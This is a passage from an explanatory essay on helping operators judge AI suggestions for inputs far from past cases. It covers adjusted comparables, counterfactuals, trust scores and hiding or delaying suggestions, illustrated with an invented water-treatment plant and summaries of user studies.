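| Bathrooms | 0 | +$3,100 |
| Adjusted price (rounded) | $570,700 | $662,300 |
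| Weight, from similarity | 46% | 54% |
| Model's prediction for the comparable | $554,400 | $630,000 |

The weighted average of the adjusted prices is $620,200. Yet the model itself predicted $504,600 for the subject, which is $115,600 less.

The adjustments start from the comparables' actual sale prices. The model had underpriced the first by $45,600 and the second by $80,000. With the same weights, those errors account for about $64,000 of the gap. The other $51,000 or so arises because the trace does not follow the model exactly. Between the second comparable and the subject, the model's prediction falls by $125,400, but the trace subtracts only $47,700.

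An operator should treat these two parts differently. The model priced both similar houses too low, so it may well have priced this one too low. One participant in an early study by Zhang and colleagues reasoned this way and raised an estimate above the model's. The $51,000 is a discrepancy in the explanation and is not by itself a reason to think the house is worth more.

The individual steps are worth checking too. The first comparable is only 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) further from downtown than the subject, but this difference adds $44,800. A valuer who knows the neighbourhood could judge whether 80 metres is worth that much. Without the two distance adjustments, the estimate would be about $573,700.

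The adjusted prices still differ by $91,600, compared with $110,000 before adjustment. *Twin Neural Network Improved k-Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2023) describes a more general check, in which the predicted differences around any loop of cases should add up to zero and a remainder is a sign of uncertainty. Here the loop runs from the first comparable to the subject (−$29,300), then to the second comparable (+$47,700), and back to the first by the real difference in price (−$110,000), which leaves a remainder of −$91,600. A remainder of zero would not prove the adjustments right, because wrong adjustments can still be consistent with each other.

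The model's average error on this data was $107,800, so a gap of $115,600 is not unusual. The operator has some reason to go above $504,600, but not enough evidence to settle on $620,200.

### Do adjustments help people?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method without people, on house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. They report that trace adjustments came closest to both the true values and the model's predictions. For houses, salaries and crops, every method did worse as the average distance to the comparables grew. On the energy data, trace adjustments did not get worse with distance. On the drug data, distance had little effect on accuracy, probably because all the comparables were similar enough to be useful. The new cases came from the same data sets as the training records, so these results don't show how well the method would work on a flood at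 90 NTU.

They then asked 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries by giving a range they were 90% confident contained the true value. Each person used one of four displays: unadjusted comparables, comparables with a linear regression fitted across them, linear adjustments, or trace adjustments. People with trace adjustments gave narrower ranges, with midpoints closer to the true value. The regression and the linear adjustments did not clearly improve on unadjusted comparables.

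Everyone in the experiment saw comparables and the model's prediction, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether people did better than the model alone. We should also treat the narrower ranges with some caution, because participants earned a bonus only when their range was both correct and narrow.

The earlier study, in which 25 students thought aloud, shows how adjustments might mislead. One student felt more confident because the adjusted values were close together. But the same model had adjusted all of them, which tends to bring the values together whether or not the model is right about the subject. Another student was convinced after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the detailed steps. An operator who does the same would miss an oddity like the $44,800 for 80 metres.

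### How many cases to show

Most of the benefit came from the second comparable. Participants' errors fell clearly from one comparable to two, did not change significantly from two to three by the study's threshold, and rose from three to four. The ranges stopped narrowing after two.

The computed estimates, in contrast, kept improving with up to eight comparables. A system can therefore average over many cases but display only two or three. Valuers often use more. Cheetham and Bonissone kept four to eight, and Fannie Mae, which buys American mortgages, required at least three in its *Comparable Sales* (2025) guidance. But a traditional valuation took about four days, according to Cheetham and Bonissone, and an operator may have minutes.

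It also matters which side of the input the cases lie on. Cheetham and Bonissone preferred to include at least one comparable that needed a net increase and one that needed a net decrease, so that real prices would usually lie on both sides of the estimate. In the $620,200 example, both comparables needed a decrease. The water plant cannot bracket today's reading either, because none of its past cases had cloudier water.

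### Errors that adjustment cannot remove

If a trace follows the model exactly, the adjusted value of a past case is

recorded value + (model's prediction for the new input − model's prediction for the past case).

This equals the model's prediction for the new input plus a correction for its error on the past case. The correction cancels any error the model makes equally on both inputs, but not any further error on the new input.

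In the invented coagulant example, the suggested dose was 1 mg/L too low on ordinary days and 15 mg/L too low during floods. Suppose the operator in case A, an ordinary day, used the right dose. Adjusting from case A would add 1 mg/L to today's suggestion, but today is a flood day, so the dose would still be 14 mg/L too low. Adjusting from any of ten ordinary days would lead to the same wrong dose, and the agreement among them would look reassuring.

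Splitting the 50 NTU difference between case A and today's river into five steps of 10 would not solve this, because each step, however modest it looks, would take the operator further outside the records. Leake and Ye's *Learning to Improve Efficiency for Adaptation Paths* describes chains of adaptations for differences too large for a single rule. Each adaptation in such a chain needs a sound rule, and the plant has none above 40 NTU.

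For decisions between categories, Zhang and colleagues suggest tracing the model's probability for a category instead of a price. At the plant, the trace would show how the probability of KEEP changes as the water gets cloudier. That could be worse than no explanation. Hein and colleagues proved that some networks grow more confident as inputs move away from their training data, so the case for KEEP might seem to the operator to get stronger at every step.

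Five property professionals whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed distrusted large adjustments, and one said they suggest the comparables "are not similar enough". Another warned that the hypothetical houses have no market price, so basing the next step on them may add uncertainty. A third, who often struggled to find enough comparables, liked the idea of using the hypothetical houses as additional references, but that would count the model's guesses as evidence for its own suggestion. The professionals wanted the display to label the steps clearly as hypothetical, and a plant should do the same with any river condition that nobody has recorded.

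### When to stop adjusting

Cheetham and Bonissone dropped a comparable if any single adjustment exceeded 10% of its sale price, the net adjustment exceeded 15%, or the gross adjustment exceeded 25%. If they could not find four similar comparables, the system might give no estimate. These rules would exclude both comparables in the $620,200 example, because their living-area adjustments alone are 12.8% and 13.9%.

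General Electric's valuation tool also predicted the size of its own error. *Case-Based Reasoning at General Electric* (Cheetham, Varma and Goebel, 2001) reports that the tool predicted a low error for 63% of the test properties, and that its average error on those was 5%. Where it predicted a high error, the company could send a human valuer.

Fannie Mae once had similar guidelines of 15% net and 25% gross, but dropped them after analysing valuation data (*Selling Guide Announcement SEL-2014-16*, 2014). Its *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) told valuers to make whatever adjustment the market supported. If buyers paid $100 per square foot, a rule of thumb of $20 was wrong, even if the resulting adjustment looked modest. Valuers could use sales that were not truly comparable if they explained why.

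This is a fair objection to fixed percentages, since a large adjustment with good evidence is better than a small one without any. But a mortgage valuer normally has to arrive at a figure. An operator at the plant can wait for a laboratory test, so the plant can afford a stricter rule, based on evidence instead of size. I would have the system stop adjusting and report that no past case applies if any of these is true:

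- The adjustment goes further beyond the recorded range than engineers have tested. They can test this by hiding the cloudiest records and adjusting the others to match them. Hiding everything above 30 NTU, for example, would show how well the plant can extrapolate by up to 10 NTU.
- Two models that fit the records equally well give adjustments that lead to different actions. If the recorded doses rise by 0.4 mg/L per NTU, a straight-line formula adds 20 mg/L for today's extra 50 NTU, while a system that copies the nearest case adds nothing.
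- The adjusted cases still disagree by enough to change the action.
- A quick test gives a different result today than it did in the past case. López de Mántaras and colleagues describe a system by Simoudis and Miller that stored test results with each case and treated a case as relevant only if the new problem gave the same results.

Nobody has tested this combination with operators. At the invented plant, the first condition is enough to rule out case A, and the display could read:

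> No past case applies. The water in the nearest one was 50 NTU clearer, and our records do not show how to adjust for that difference.

The display should then leave out any adjusted dose or probability, because the operator could mistake it for evidence. After the flood, the plant should store the operator's action and its outcome, which would give the system its first real case near 90 NTU.

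## Showing what would have changed the suggestion

When no past case applies to an input, the operator can still examine how the system reached its suggestion. One way is to ask what change to the input would have led to a different suggestion. Researchers call the answer a *counterfactual*. A bank's software, for example, might have approved a loan if the applicant had asked for slightly less. A counterfactual can reveal a flaw in the system's rule, but the operator can also mistake it for evidence about conditions that nobody has recorded.

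### Real cases, generated counterfactuals and archetypes

A *counterfactual case* is the closest real record with a different action from the one suggested. At the invented water plant, where the system suggests KEEP for a river at 90 NTU and 4 °C, this is case E (30 NTU, 18 °C, SWITCH), at a distance of 6.62. If there are more than two actions, the system can show the closest case for each. For numerical actions, such as a dose, Hazard and colleagues suggest in their patent looking for a case where the action differs a lot but the conditions differ little. In an invented example with a suggested dose of 20 mg/L, a past case with 26 mg/L at a distance of 2 (3 mg/L per unit of distance) would be a better choice than one with 40 mg/L at a distance of 10 (2 mg/L per unit).

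A *generated counterfactual* is an invented variant of the input, changed just enough to change the suggestion. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, describe the usual way to find one, which Wachter and colleagues proposed. The software looks for the variant *x*′ of the input *x* that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the variant and *y*′ is the output that would count as a different suggestion, so the first term is large until the suggestion changes. The second term, *d*, is the size of the change to the input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. To compute *d*, the software divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adds the results.

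Adding the changes without squaring them favours variants that differ in only one or two features, which are easier to understand. Keane and Smyth imagine an app that judges an 80 kg man to be over the alcohol limit for driving after he drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach. A good counterfactual is the same man drinking the same amount over an hour and a half. A bad one is a woman who drank slightly more, over three hours, after a meal, because nobody could tell which difference mattered.

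An *archetype* is the real case with the suggested action that is farthest from every case with another action, so its recorded action is the least likely to be a mistake. Of the plant's cases A, B and C, the archetype is C, which is the farthest from E, at a distance of 2.65. Today's river is 5.50 from C, so it does not resemble a clear KEEP day.

Hazard and colleagues' patent also uses these distances to decide when a system can act without review. The system may act if the archetype is close to the input or if the counterfactual cases are far from it. The counterfactual rule makes sense for ordinary inputs, but an input that is far from every case also satisfies it. On an ordinary day with 37 NTU and 7 °C, case E is 2.31 away. With a threshold of 5, this rule would send that ordinary reading to the operator but leave the intake open in today's flood without review. The archetype rule would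 send the flood reading to the operator and let the system act on the ordinary one, which is 0.45 from C.

### The trust score

Dividing one distance by the other avoids the worst of this problem. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, called the result a *trust score*. They first discard a chosen share of each category's cases, those in the sparsest regions, because some of these may be errors. They then divide the input's distance to the nearest case in any other category by its distance to the nearest case in the suggested category. A high score means that the input is much closer to the suggested category than to any other, and a score below 1 means that another category is closer.

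In their experiments, this score identified correct predictions better than the model's own confidence did when the data had a small or moderate number of features. It was less successful with many features, where the results depended on the representation they used to measure distance. Jiang and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that a model with a high score probably agrees with the best possible classifier for those features. That classifier can still often be wrong if the features do not contain enough information, so the score can help detect unreasonable suggestions but will miss some mistaken ones.

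The table gives trust scores for three readings at the invented plant, calculated from only cases A, B, C and E, with none of them discarded.

| Reading (invented) | Suggestion | Nearest case with that action | Nearest case with the other action | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 NTU, 7 °C | KEEP | 0.36 | 2.31 | 6.40 |
| 30 NTU, 13 °C | SWITCH | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 90 NTU, 4 °C (today) | KEEP | 5.02 | 6.62 | 1.32 |

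Today's input is nearly as far from a case that supports KEEP as from one that opposes it. We should expect a score near 1 for a far input. Cases A and E are 2.60 apart, so no input's distances to them can differ by more than 2.60. For an input 5.02 from A, the score cannot exceed 1 + 2.60/5.02, or 1.52, and this limit falls towards 1 as the input moves farther away. In this respect the trust score is better than the neural networks in Hein and colleagues' proof, whose confidence can increase with distance.

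But the score is also near 1 for the reading at 30 NTU and 13 °C, which is ambiguous but not far from past cases. An operator who saw only 1.13 and 1.32 could not tell which reading had no similar past case, so the display should also show the distances. The plant's score can also never fall below 1, because the system always copies the nearest case. The score is more useful for checking a separate model, such as a neural network, whose suggestion can differ from the nearest cases.

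### What would make the plant switch

Suppose today's turbidity stays at 90 NTU and the water gets warmer. Case A is the nearest until 16 °C, then B is the nearest until about 26 °C, when E becomes the nearest. The generated counterfactual is therefore "the system would suggest SWITCH if the water were 26 °C."

This is the smallest change if the software adds up the scaled differences, as in the usual formula. With the plant's Euclidean distance, the smallest change would be to 74 NTU and 22 °C, which is harder to interpret because both features change. That change would also suggest that slightly clearer water makes switching more likely.

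That odd suggestion accurately describes the rule. The table shows how warm the water must be before the system suggests SWITCH.

| Turbidity | Temperature at which the suggestion becomes SWITCH |
|---|---|
| 40 NTU | 15 °C |
| 60 NTU | 19 °C |
| 90 NTU | 26 °C |
| 200 NTU | 50 °C |

The cloudier the river, the warmer it has to be before the system suggests switching. No one designed this rule. It arises because the water was clearer in case E than in case B, so extra turbidity brings the input relatively closer to B.

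If the temperature stays at 4 °C and the turbidity rises, the suggestion never changes. At 900 NTU, the distance to case A would be 86.0 and the distance to case E would be 87.0, so the system would still suggest KEEP. Every past case has lower turbidity than the flood, so extra turbidity adds nearly the same amount to every distance and A remains the nearest.

This failure to find a counterfactual is more useful to the operator than the 26 °C answer, because turbidity is the feature that makes today's input unusual, and at this temperature it has no effect on the rule's suggestion. An operator may not know whether the plant can treat water at 90 NTU, but can be fairly sure it cannot treat water at 900 NTU. The rule suggests KEEP at both levels, so it does not account for the plant's limits.

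Software can run this check by moving each feature that is outside the recorded range much further out and reporting whether the suggestion ever changes. But a change would not prove the rule right. A straight-line formula might switch at 150 NTU only because someone extended a line fitted to clearer water.

### Is the counterfactual plausible?

A generated counterfactual may describe something that could never happen. Keane and Smyth give the example of advising a loan applicant to earn a million dollars. Engineers can forbid changes to certain features, such as a person's sex, but ruling out unrealistic combinations is harder. The plant's counterfactual at 90 NTU and 26 °C is 6.21 from its nearest past case, even farther than today's flood is.

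Real cases avoid this problem because they happened, but suitable ones are scarce. Keane and Smyth compared pairs of cases with different answers in 20 widely used data sets and counted a pair as good if it differed in no more than two features. In nearly every data set, fewer than 1% of pairs were good. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal helped only a little. At the water plant, every pair with different answers would count as good, because the plant records only two features. But a counterfactual that differs in few features isn't necessarily close. Case E differs from today's river by 60 NTU and 14 °C.

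Keane and Smyth combine the two approaches. Their software finds a good pair among the past cases and uses it as a pattern for generating a counterfactual for the new input. If two drinkers differed only in how long they spent drinking, and only one was over the limit, the software would try changing the duration for the new person too. It then runs the model on the changed input to see whether the answer changes. The pair shows that such a change is realistic, but only under the conditions in which the pair was recorded.

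Other methods penalise counterfactuals that look unlike the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes several that use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs ordinary inputs well and strange ones badly, so the software can add the reconstruction error to the quantity it minimises. An earlier study cited in the paper reported that, without such a safeguard, up to 30% of generated counterfactuals in some domains fell outside the data. With images, the smallest change that alters a model's answer can be invisible to people.

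When an input is already far from the data, this safeguard forces a choice between a counterfactual that is close to the input but implausible and one that is plausible but very different from it. At the plant, the plausible counterfactual is just another past case from clearer water.

Delaney and colleagues also asked people to make their own counterfactuals for digits and doodles that a network had misclassified. People made meaningful edits that were larger than necessary and brought the image closer to a typical example of the right category. This fits Ford and Keane's finding that typical examples helped people spot misread digits better than the nearest examples did.

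Generated counterfactuals can help people more than real ones. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) asked participants to work out which of two AI agents was flawed. With generated counterfactuals, 90% identified it, far more than with real counterfactuals retrieved by nearest-neighbour search. Participants who saw the real ones often said the images confused them. A real image can differ from the current one in many irrelevant ways, whereas a generator can change only the relevant details. However, participants were diagnosing an agent's general weakness, and an operator judging one suggestion may need something different.

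### Do counterfactuals improve decisions?

Researchers have proposed more than 100 ways to generate counterfactuals but have seldom tested them on people. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only 7% of papers compared rival methods in a user study. The existing experiments show fairly consistently that people like counterfactuals, but their results conflict on whether counterfactuals help.

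Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI's predictions. One group saw no explanation, and another saw an importance score for each feature. A third saw *point counterfactuals*, which give a single value at which the prediction would change. The last group saw *interval counterfactuals*, which give a range of such values. At the water plant, a point counterfactual would be "26 °C" and an interval counterfactual would be "26 °C or warmer".

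People shown interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than people shown no explanation. People shown point counterfactuals also tended to make better estimates, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079) and so did not confirm the benefits that some earlier studies had found. The differences between the kinds of explanation were not statistically significant either, so the experiment does not establish that intervals are better than points, although Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior.

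Participants then estimated prices without seeing the AI's predictions, and also guessed what the AI would predict. The groups did equally well on both tasks, so any benefit from the intervals did not carry over. In a final task, participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own. Those with intervals chose the AI more often, which was generally sensible because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own estimates. But when the researchers hid three of the ten features, the groups no longer differed measurably, and all of them chose the AI more than half the time. People have less information for checking the AI when features are missing, as they do when an input is far from any past case, although the two situations are not the same.

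*ACTER* (2024) found a similar gap between how people rated counterfactuals and how well they used them. Its software generates sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure, such as a car crash. Non-experts rated these sequences as more useful and more detailed than explanations that suggested no change of action, but the sequences made them no better at diagnosing or correcting the failures.

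The wording of an explanation can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, Celar compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. For a driver under the alcohol limit, a counterfactual explanation might be that the driver would have been over it on an empty stomach, and the causal version that the driver was under it because of a full stomach. Some participants studied 16 decisions by a drink-driving app, while others studied a chemical safety app that used the same underlying cases with unfamiliar technical labels. All then judged 16 new cases without the app.

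Participants predicted the app's decisions equally accurately with both kinds of explanation. Familiarity made more difference: they predicted 66% of decisions correctly for drink-driving, the more familiar subject, and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. When participants had to decide what they would do themselves, those who had seen counterfactuals made more accurate decisions in both subjects. Counterfactuals lost this advantage when the app was wrong, and familiarity stopped helping too. This is discouraging for an operator facing a flood, because the suggestion may well be wrong and the conditions are unfamiliar. All participants saw explanations, so these experiments cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

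A more direct approach is to give people reasons against the AI's suggestion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested these *counter-explanations* by showing them only when people's trust in the AI was high. In those cases, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8–20%. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with none. *Adjust for Trust* suggests that people examine them less carefully when they always appear. A plant could show them only for readings far from its past cases, although nobody knows whether distance would work as well as trust for choosing when to show them.

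### Explaining the difference from the operator's own answer

A counterfactual changes the input, while a *contrastive explanation* keeps the input the same and compares two possible answers. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains why the AI chose something else. In the experiment, which was about recommending exercises, one model chose an exercise and another predicted the average person's choice. Software then identified the considerations on which the two choices differed, and a language model wrote the explanation.

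The experiment split 628 people into five groups. One group had no AI, and another saw ordinary explanations, which listed the reasons for the AI's choice. The other three saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with a predicted human choice, a random alternative, or the participant's own earlier answer. People who saw the comparison with the predicted choice improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions while using the AI were no less accurate. People who saw the comparison with a random alternative improved somewhat less, though the difference was only marginally significant.

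People who had to answer first learned about as much as those who saw a predicted choice, but they felt less competent and less in control. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning. Teaching skills could still help with far inputs in the long run, because an operator who understands water treatment can use that knowledge when no past case is close. During the flood, a contrastive explanation can only be as good as the AI's reasons for KEEP, and the main reason here is that an operator kept the intake open in much clearer water. A model of what operators usually think would also have no flood decisions to learn from.

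### Mistaking the system's rule for a cause

People readily interpret a counterfactual as a causal claim. If the display shows that the system would suggest SWITCH at 26 °C, an operator may conclude that warm water is harder to treat. The system has learned only that someone chose SWITCH on a warm day. The log for case E might show that the operator switched because of an algal bloom, which the plant does not record as a feature.

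Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this by asking 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, on raising his salary. One group considered nine factors without any mention of AI. A second group learned that an AI had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

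The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend that Tom change these factors to earn more. Knowing only the AI's prediction had no such effect. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, the counterfactuals did not change people's views of how well each factor *predicts* salary, so they specifically affected beliefs about causes. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to correct this by pointing out that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes, which weakened the effect.

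The plant can adapt this correction by adding "This describes how the system chooses, not what makes water treatable." The correction reduced the error but may not have removed it, so leaving out a useless counterfactual is safer than showing it with a disclaimer.

### What would make the system more certain?

Counterfactuals can also explain a model's confidence. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) searches for the smallest change to the input that moves the confidence past a chosen threshold without changing the suggestion. In one example, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earns less than $50,000. If the same person were a manager, the prediction would not change but the confidence would fall to 30.1%.

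Le and colleagues tried two displays, a table of such examples and a graph of how the model's confidence varies with one feature. Both improved people's understanding and trust compared with no explanation. The researchers tested understanding by asking which of several people the model would be most confident about, and they measured trust with a questionnaire. Neither measure shows that people became better at rejecting wrong suggestions, and more trust would be harmful if the suggestion were wrong.

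The idea is more promising for far inputs if the system explains an input's distance from past cases instead of the model's confidence. At the invented plant, with the water still at 4 °C, turbidity would have to fall from 90 to about 47 NTU to bring today's reading within 0.8 of a past case, the plant's limit for a close match. The display could show: "This reading would be close to a past case if turbidity were 47 NTU or lower." Unlike the 26 °C counterfactual, this one points to turbidity, the feature that makes the input unusual.

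### When a counterfactual tests the suggestion

A counterfactual can test a suggestion when past cases surround the change it describes and the operator can check the feature that changes. For example, at the ordinary reading of 30 NTU and 13 °C, the system suggests SWITCH, but it would suggest KEEP at 12.6 °C. Cases B and E lie on either side of that point, at 9 °C and 18 °C. The operator can see that the suggestion depends on a difference of 0.4 °C, which is less than a typical error for a thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The operator could reasonably measure the temperature again or give the suggestion less weight.

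No past case is close to today's river (90 NTU, 4 °C) or to the counterfactual (90 NTU, 26 °C). The suggestion switches at 26 °C because of the scaling and the positions of a few distant records, and a different scale would move the switch. The counterfactual therefore only describes how the system extrapolates, and waiting for the river to warm up or checking the thermometer would not reveal whether the plant can treat the water.

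Engineers can make this distinction automatically by measuring how far each counterfactual is from the past cases. If it is beyond the usual limit, the system should not present it as a reason for or against the suggestion. It can still report the result of pushing the unusual feature further, because that result reveals a defect in the rule without relying on evidence from floods. For today's reading, the display could replace the 26 °C counterfactual with this:

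> At 4 °C, the system suggests KEEP however cloudy the water is, even at 900 NTU. Its records stop at 40 NTU, so this suggestion does not account for the plant's treatment limit.

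## Showing, delaying or hiding the suggestion and its reasons

Even with a warning and an accurate list of past cases, the display for today's flood shows the suggestion KEEP, which can sway operators who know it is weak. The designer could instead show the suggestion only after the operator has made a judgement, or hide it and leave the decision to the operator. Both approaches have reduced over-reliance in experiments, but each can also cause other errors.

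### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

Engineers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation. They collect answers from people working without AI and from the AI separately, then calculate how well the two would do together if people answered wherever the AI abstained. This assumes that people who learn the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would have without any AI.

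Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. A patient can have any combination of these causes or none. For each patient, the clinicians made three decisions: whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI scored each cause from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant "likely".

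Every clinician treated three patients alone and then six with the AI. One group saw all the AI's scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". They chose which scores to hide by comparing them with the known diagnoses, so nearly all the hidden scores were wrong. The table covers only decisions for which the AI's score was in this mostly wrong set.

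| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores prevented almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. When a patient had pneumonia and the AI wrongly rated it unlikely, clinicians did about as badly with the deferral message as with the wrong score. Missed treatments may be the more harmful error here, because delaying antibiotics can be dangerous for a patient with a severe infection.

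The increase in missed treatments compared with no AI was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues compared each display with the clinicians' unaided work but not with the other display, so they did not test whether the improvement from 50% to 55% was significant. Clinicians also always did the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference from the baseline.

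Clinicians missed more treatments when the AI abstained, perhaps because they took "the model defers to you" to mean that the AI had found nothing. Before they could continue, they had to tick a statement that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, but they may not have remembered it. If this explanation were right, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did alone, and they did not (41% against 40%). However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

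Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores drew attention to some causes and away from others. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a blank for pneumonia already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may stop looking for other causes.

Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with hidden scores than with no AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so familiarity with such tools may not explain the difference.

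### Where announcing a deferral helped

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger these cameras, so someone has to sort the pictures with animals from the empty ones. The system passed an image to a person when the AI's score fell within a range where people were more accurate, which was about 1% of images.

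In the experiment, 198 people judged 80 of these deferred images, half of which the AI had classified wrongly. For each image, the researchers either announced the deferral or did not, and either showed the AI's answer or did not. The table gives the share of correct judgements. The bottom row is calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Deferral not mentioned | Deferral announced |
|---|---|---|
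| AI's answer hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| AI's answer shown | about 56% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its answer. Bondi and colleagues think that knowing about the deferral led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder.

Showing the AI's answer without mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. People scored 41.9% when shown a wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Wrong answers could lower accuracy more than right answers could raise it, because people already agreed with the AI on most of the images it got right.

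By these figures, showing the AI's answer does more good than harm if the AI is wrong on fewer than 5.1 / (5.1 + 8.7), or about 37%, of the deferred images. The researchers chose the images in the experiment so that the AI was wrong on 50% of them. It was wrong on only about 42% of all the images that the system deferred, and at that rate, showing the answer would have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Whether to hide a suggestion therefore depends heavily on how often the system errs on such inputs, and the invented water plant has no record of its system's error rate for water at 90 NTU.

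### One blank or several

The two studies differ in how much the AI withheld. The Serengeti task had only one question, so a deferral removed the AI's whole contribution and people had to start from the picture. The clinicians had three questions per patient and usually saw scores for some of them, so they had to interpret a missing score alongside the others. Jabbour and colleagues regard this as the main reason that results from yes-or-no tasks may not carry over to tasks with several outputs.

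Other differences between the studies could matter too. A clinician who does nothing about pneumonia has in effect decided not to treat it, while a person sorting photographs has to choose an answer either way. One study tested professionals and the other tested members of the public. Neither varied the number of outputs while holding everything else constant. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results would hold for other data, uses or people with more expertise.

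Neither study used distance from past cases to decide which suggestions to hide. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, which a working system never has. A system that hides suggestions when the input is far from any past case will hide some correct ones and still show wrong ones on ordinary inputs.

One advantage of distance is that it usually describes the whole input. Suppose the invented plant's system suggests both an intake and a coagulant dose, using the same past cases. At 90 NTU, neither suggestion has support, so the system can withhold both, which is closer to the Serengeti task. Withholding only the intake suggestion would be a mistake, because an operator who saw "Coagulant: 20 mg/L" beside a blank intake would assume that the plant was going to treat river water.

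### What to say when the system abstains

A blank screen can itself favour an action. The invented plant is drawing from the river when the flood arrives, so if the system withholds its suggestion and the operator does nothing, the result is KEEP. This resembles the clinicians' situation, where doing nothing meant leaving a disease untreated. The message should therefore state why there is no suggestion and what will happen if nobody acts:

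> We have no suggestion on whether to keep the river intake or switch, because turbidity is 90 NTU and our records only go up to 40 NTU. The intake will stay open until you close it.

The operator should then have to select an action, even if it is KEEP. If nobody responds within a few minutes, the system can sound an alarm. The message "The model defers to you" gives none of this information, and it may sound as if the AI has formed an opinion and is withholding it. Nobody has compared the two wordings, so the plant would need to test whether its message reduces missed switches.

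Hiding the suggestion also achieves little if the past cases shown are all marked KEEP, because the operator can easily infer the suggestion from them. The plant could first show only the conditions in those cases (50 NTU clearer, 2 °C warmer) and reveal the actions once the operator has recorded a judgement.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Asking operators for their own judgement first gives them an answer to compare with the suggestion. This should reduce *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whichever answer came first. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, summarise earlier experiments on this ordering. People who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, but also more prone to anchoring. Judging first reduced over-reliance. However, in studies of radiologists, those who judged first made less use of the AI's advice even though the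 AI was more accurate than they were.

Having operators judge before they see the suggestion thus tends to replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. This is worthwhile only where the system is often wrong, so a plant might reasonably require it for inputs far from any past case and not for ordinary ones. The extra step would take little time overall if it applied to one reading in a hundred, but operators may dislike it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes experiments on several ways of making people think before they accept advice, including a compulsory first answer. The methods reduced over-reliance slightly but did not significantly improve task performance, and participants liked them less than the ordinary displays.

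A delay after the suggestion appears can also help. In *Adjust for Trust*, people answering science questions had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer, but only when they had just rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the researchers instead displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared, hoping that people would take it more seriously, but this did not help.

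The same study supports timing the reasons as well as the suggestion. Doctors in its first experiment accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The counter-explanations described in the previous section reduced such errors, and reasons supporting the suggestion reduced under-reliance when trust was low. People who received the kind of explanation that suited their current trust made the best decisions overall.

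That combination would be risky on far inputs. An operator may distrust KEEP during a flood for good reasons, and a system that followed this approach would present the strongest case for KEEP to the operator who doubted it most. When the input is far, the plant could show reasons against the suggestion but no extra reasons for it. The approach would also be hard to use in practice, because the researchers measured trust in the AI by asking people after every question, and their attempts to infer it from behaviour were not accurate enough to use. The groups were small, with 20 to 30 people for each display.

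### Evidence for and against each action

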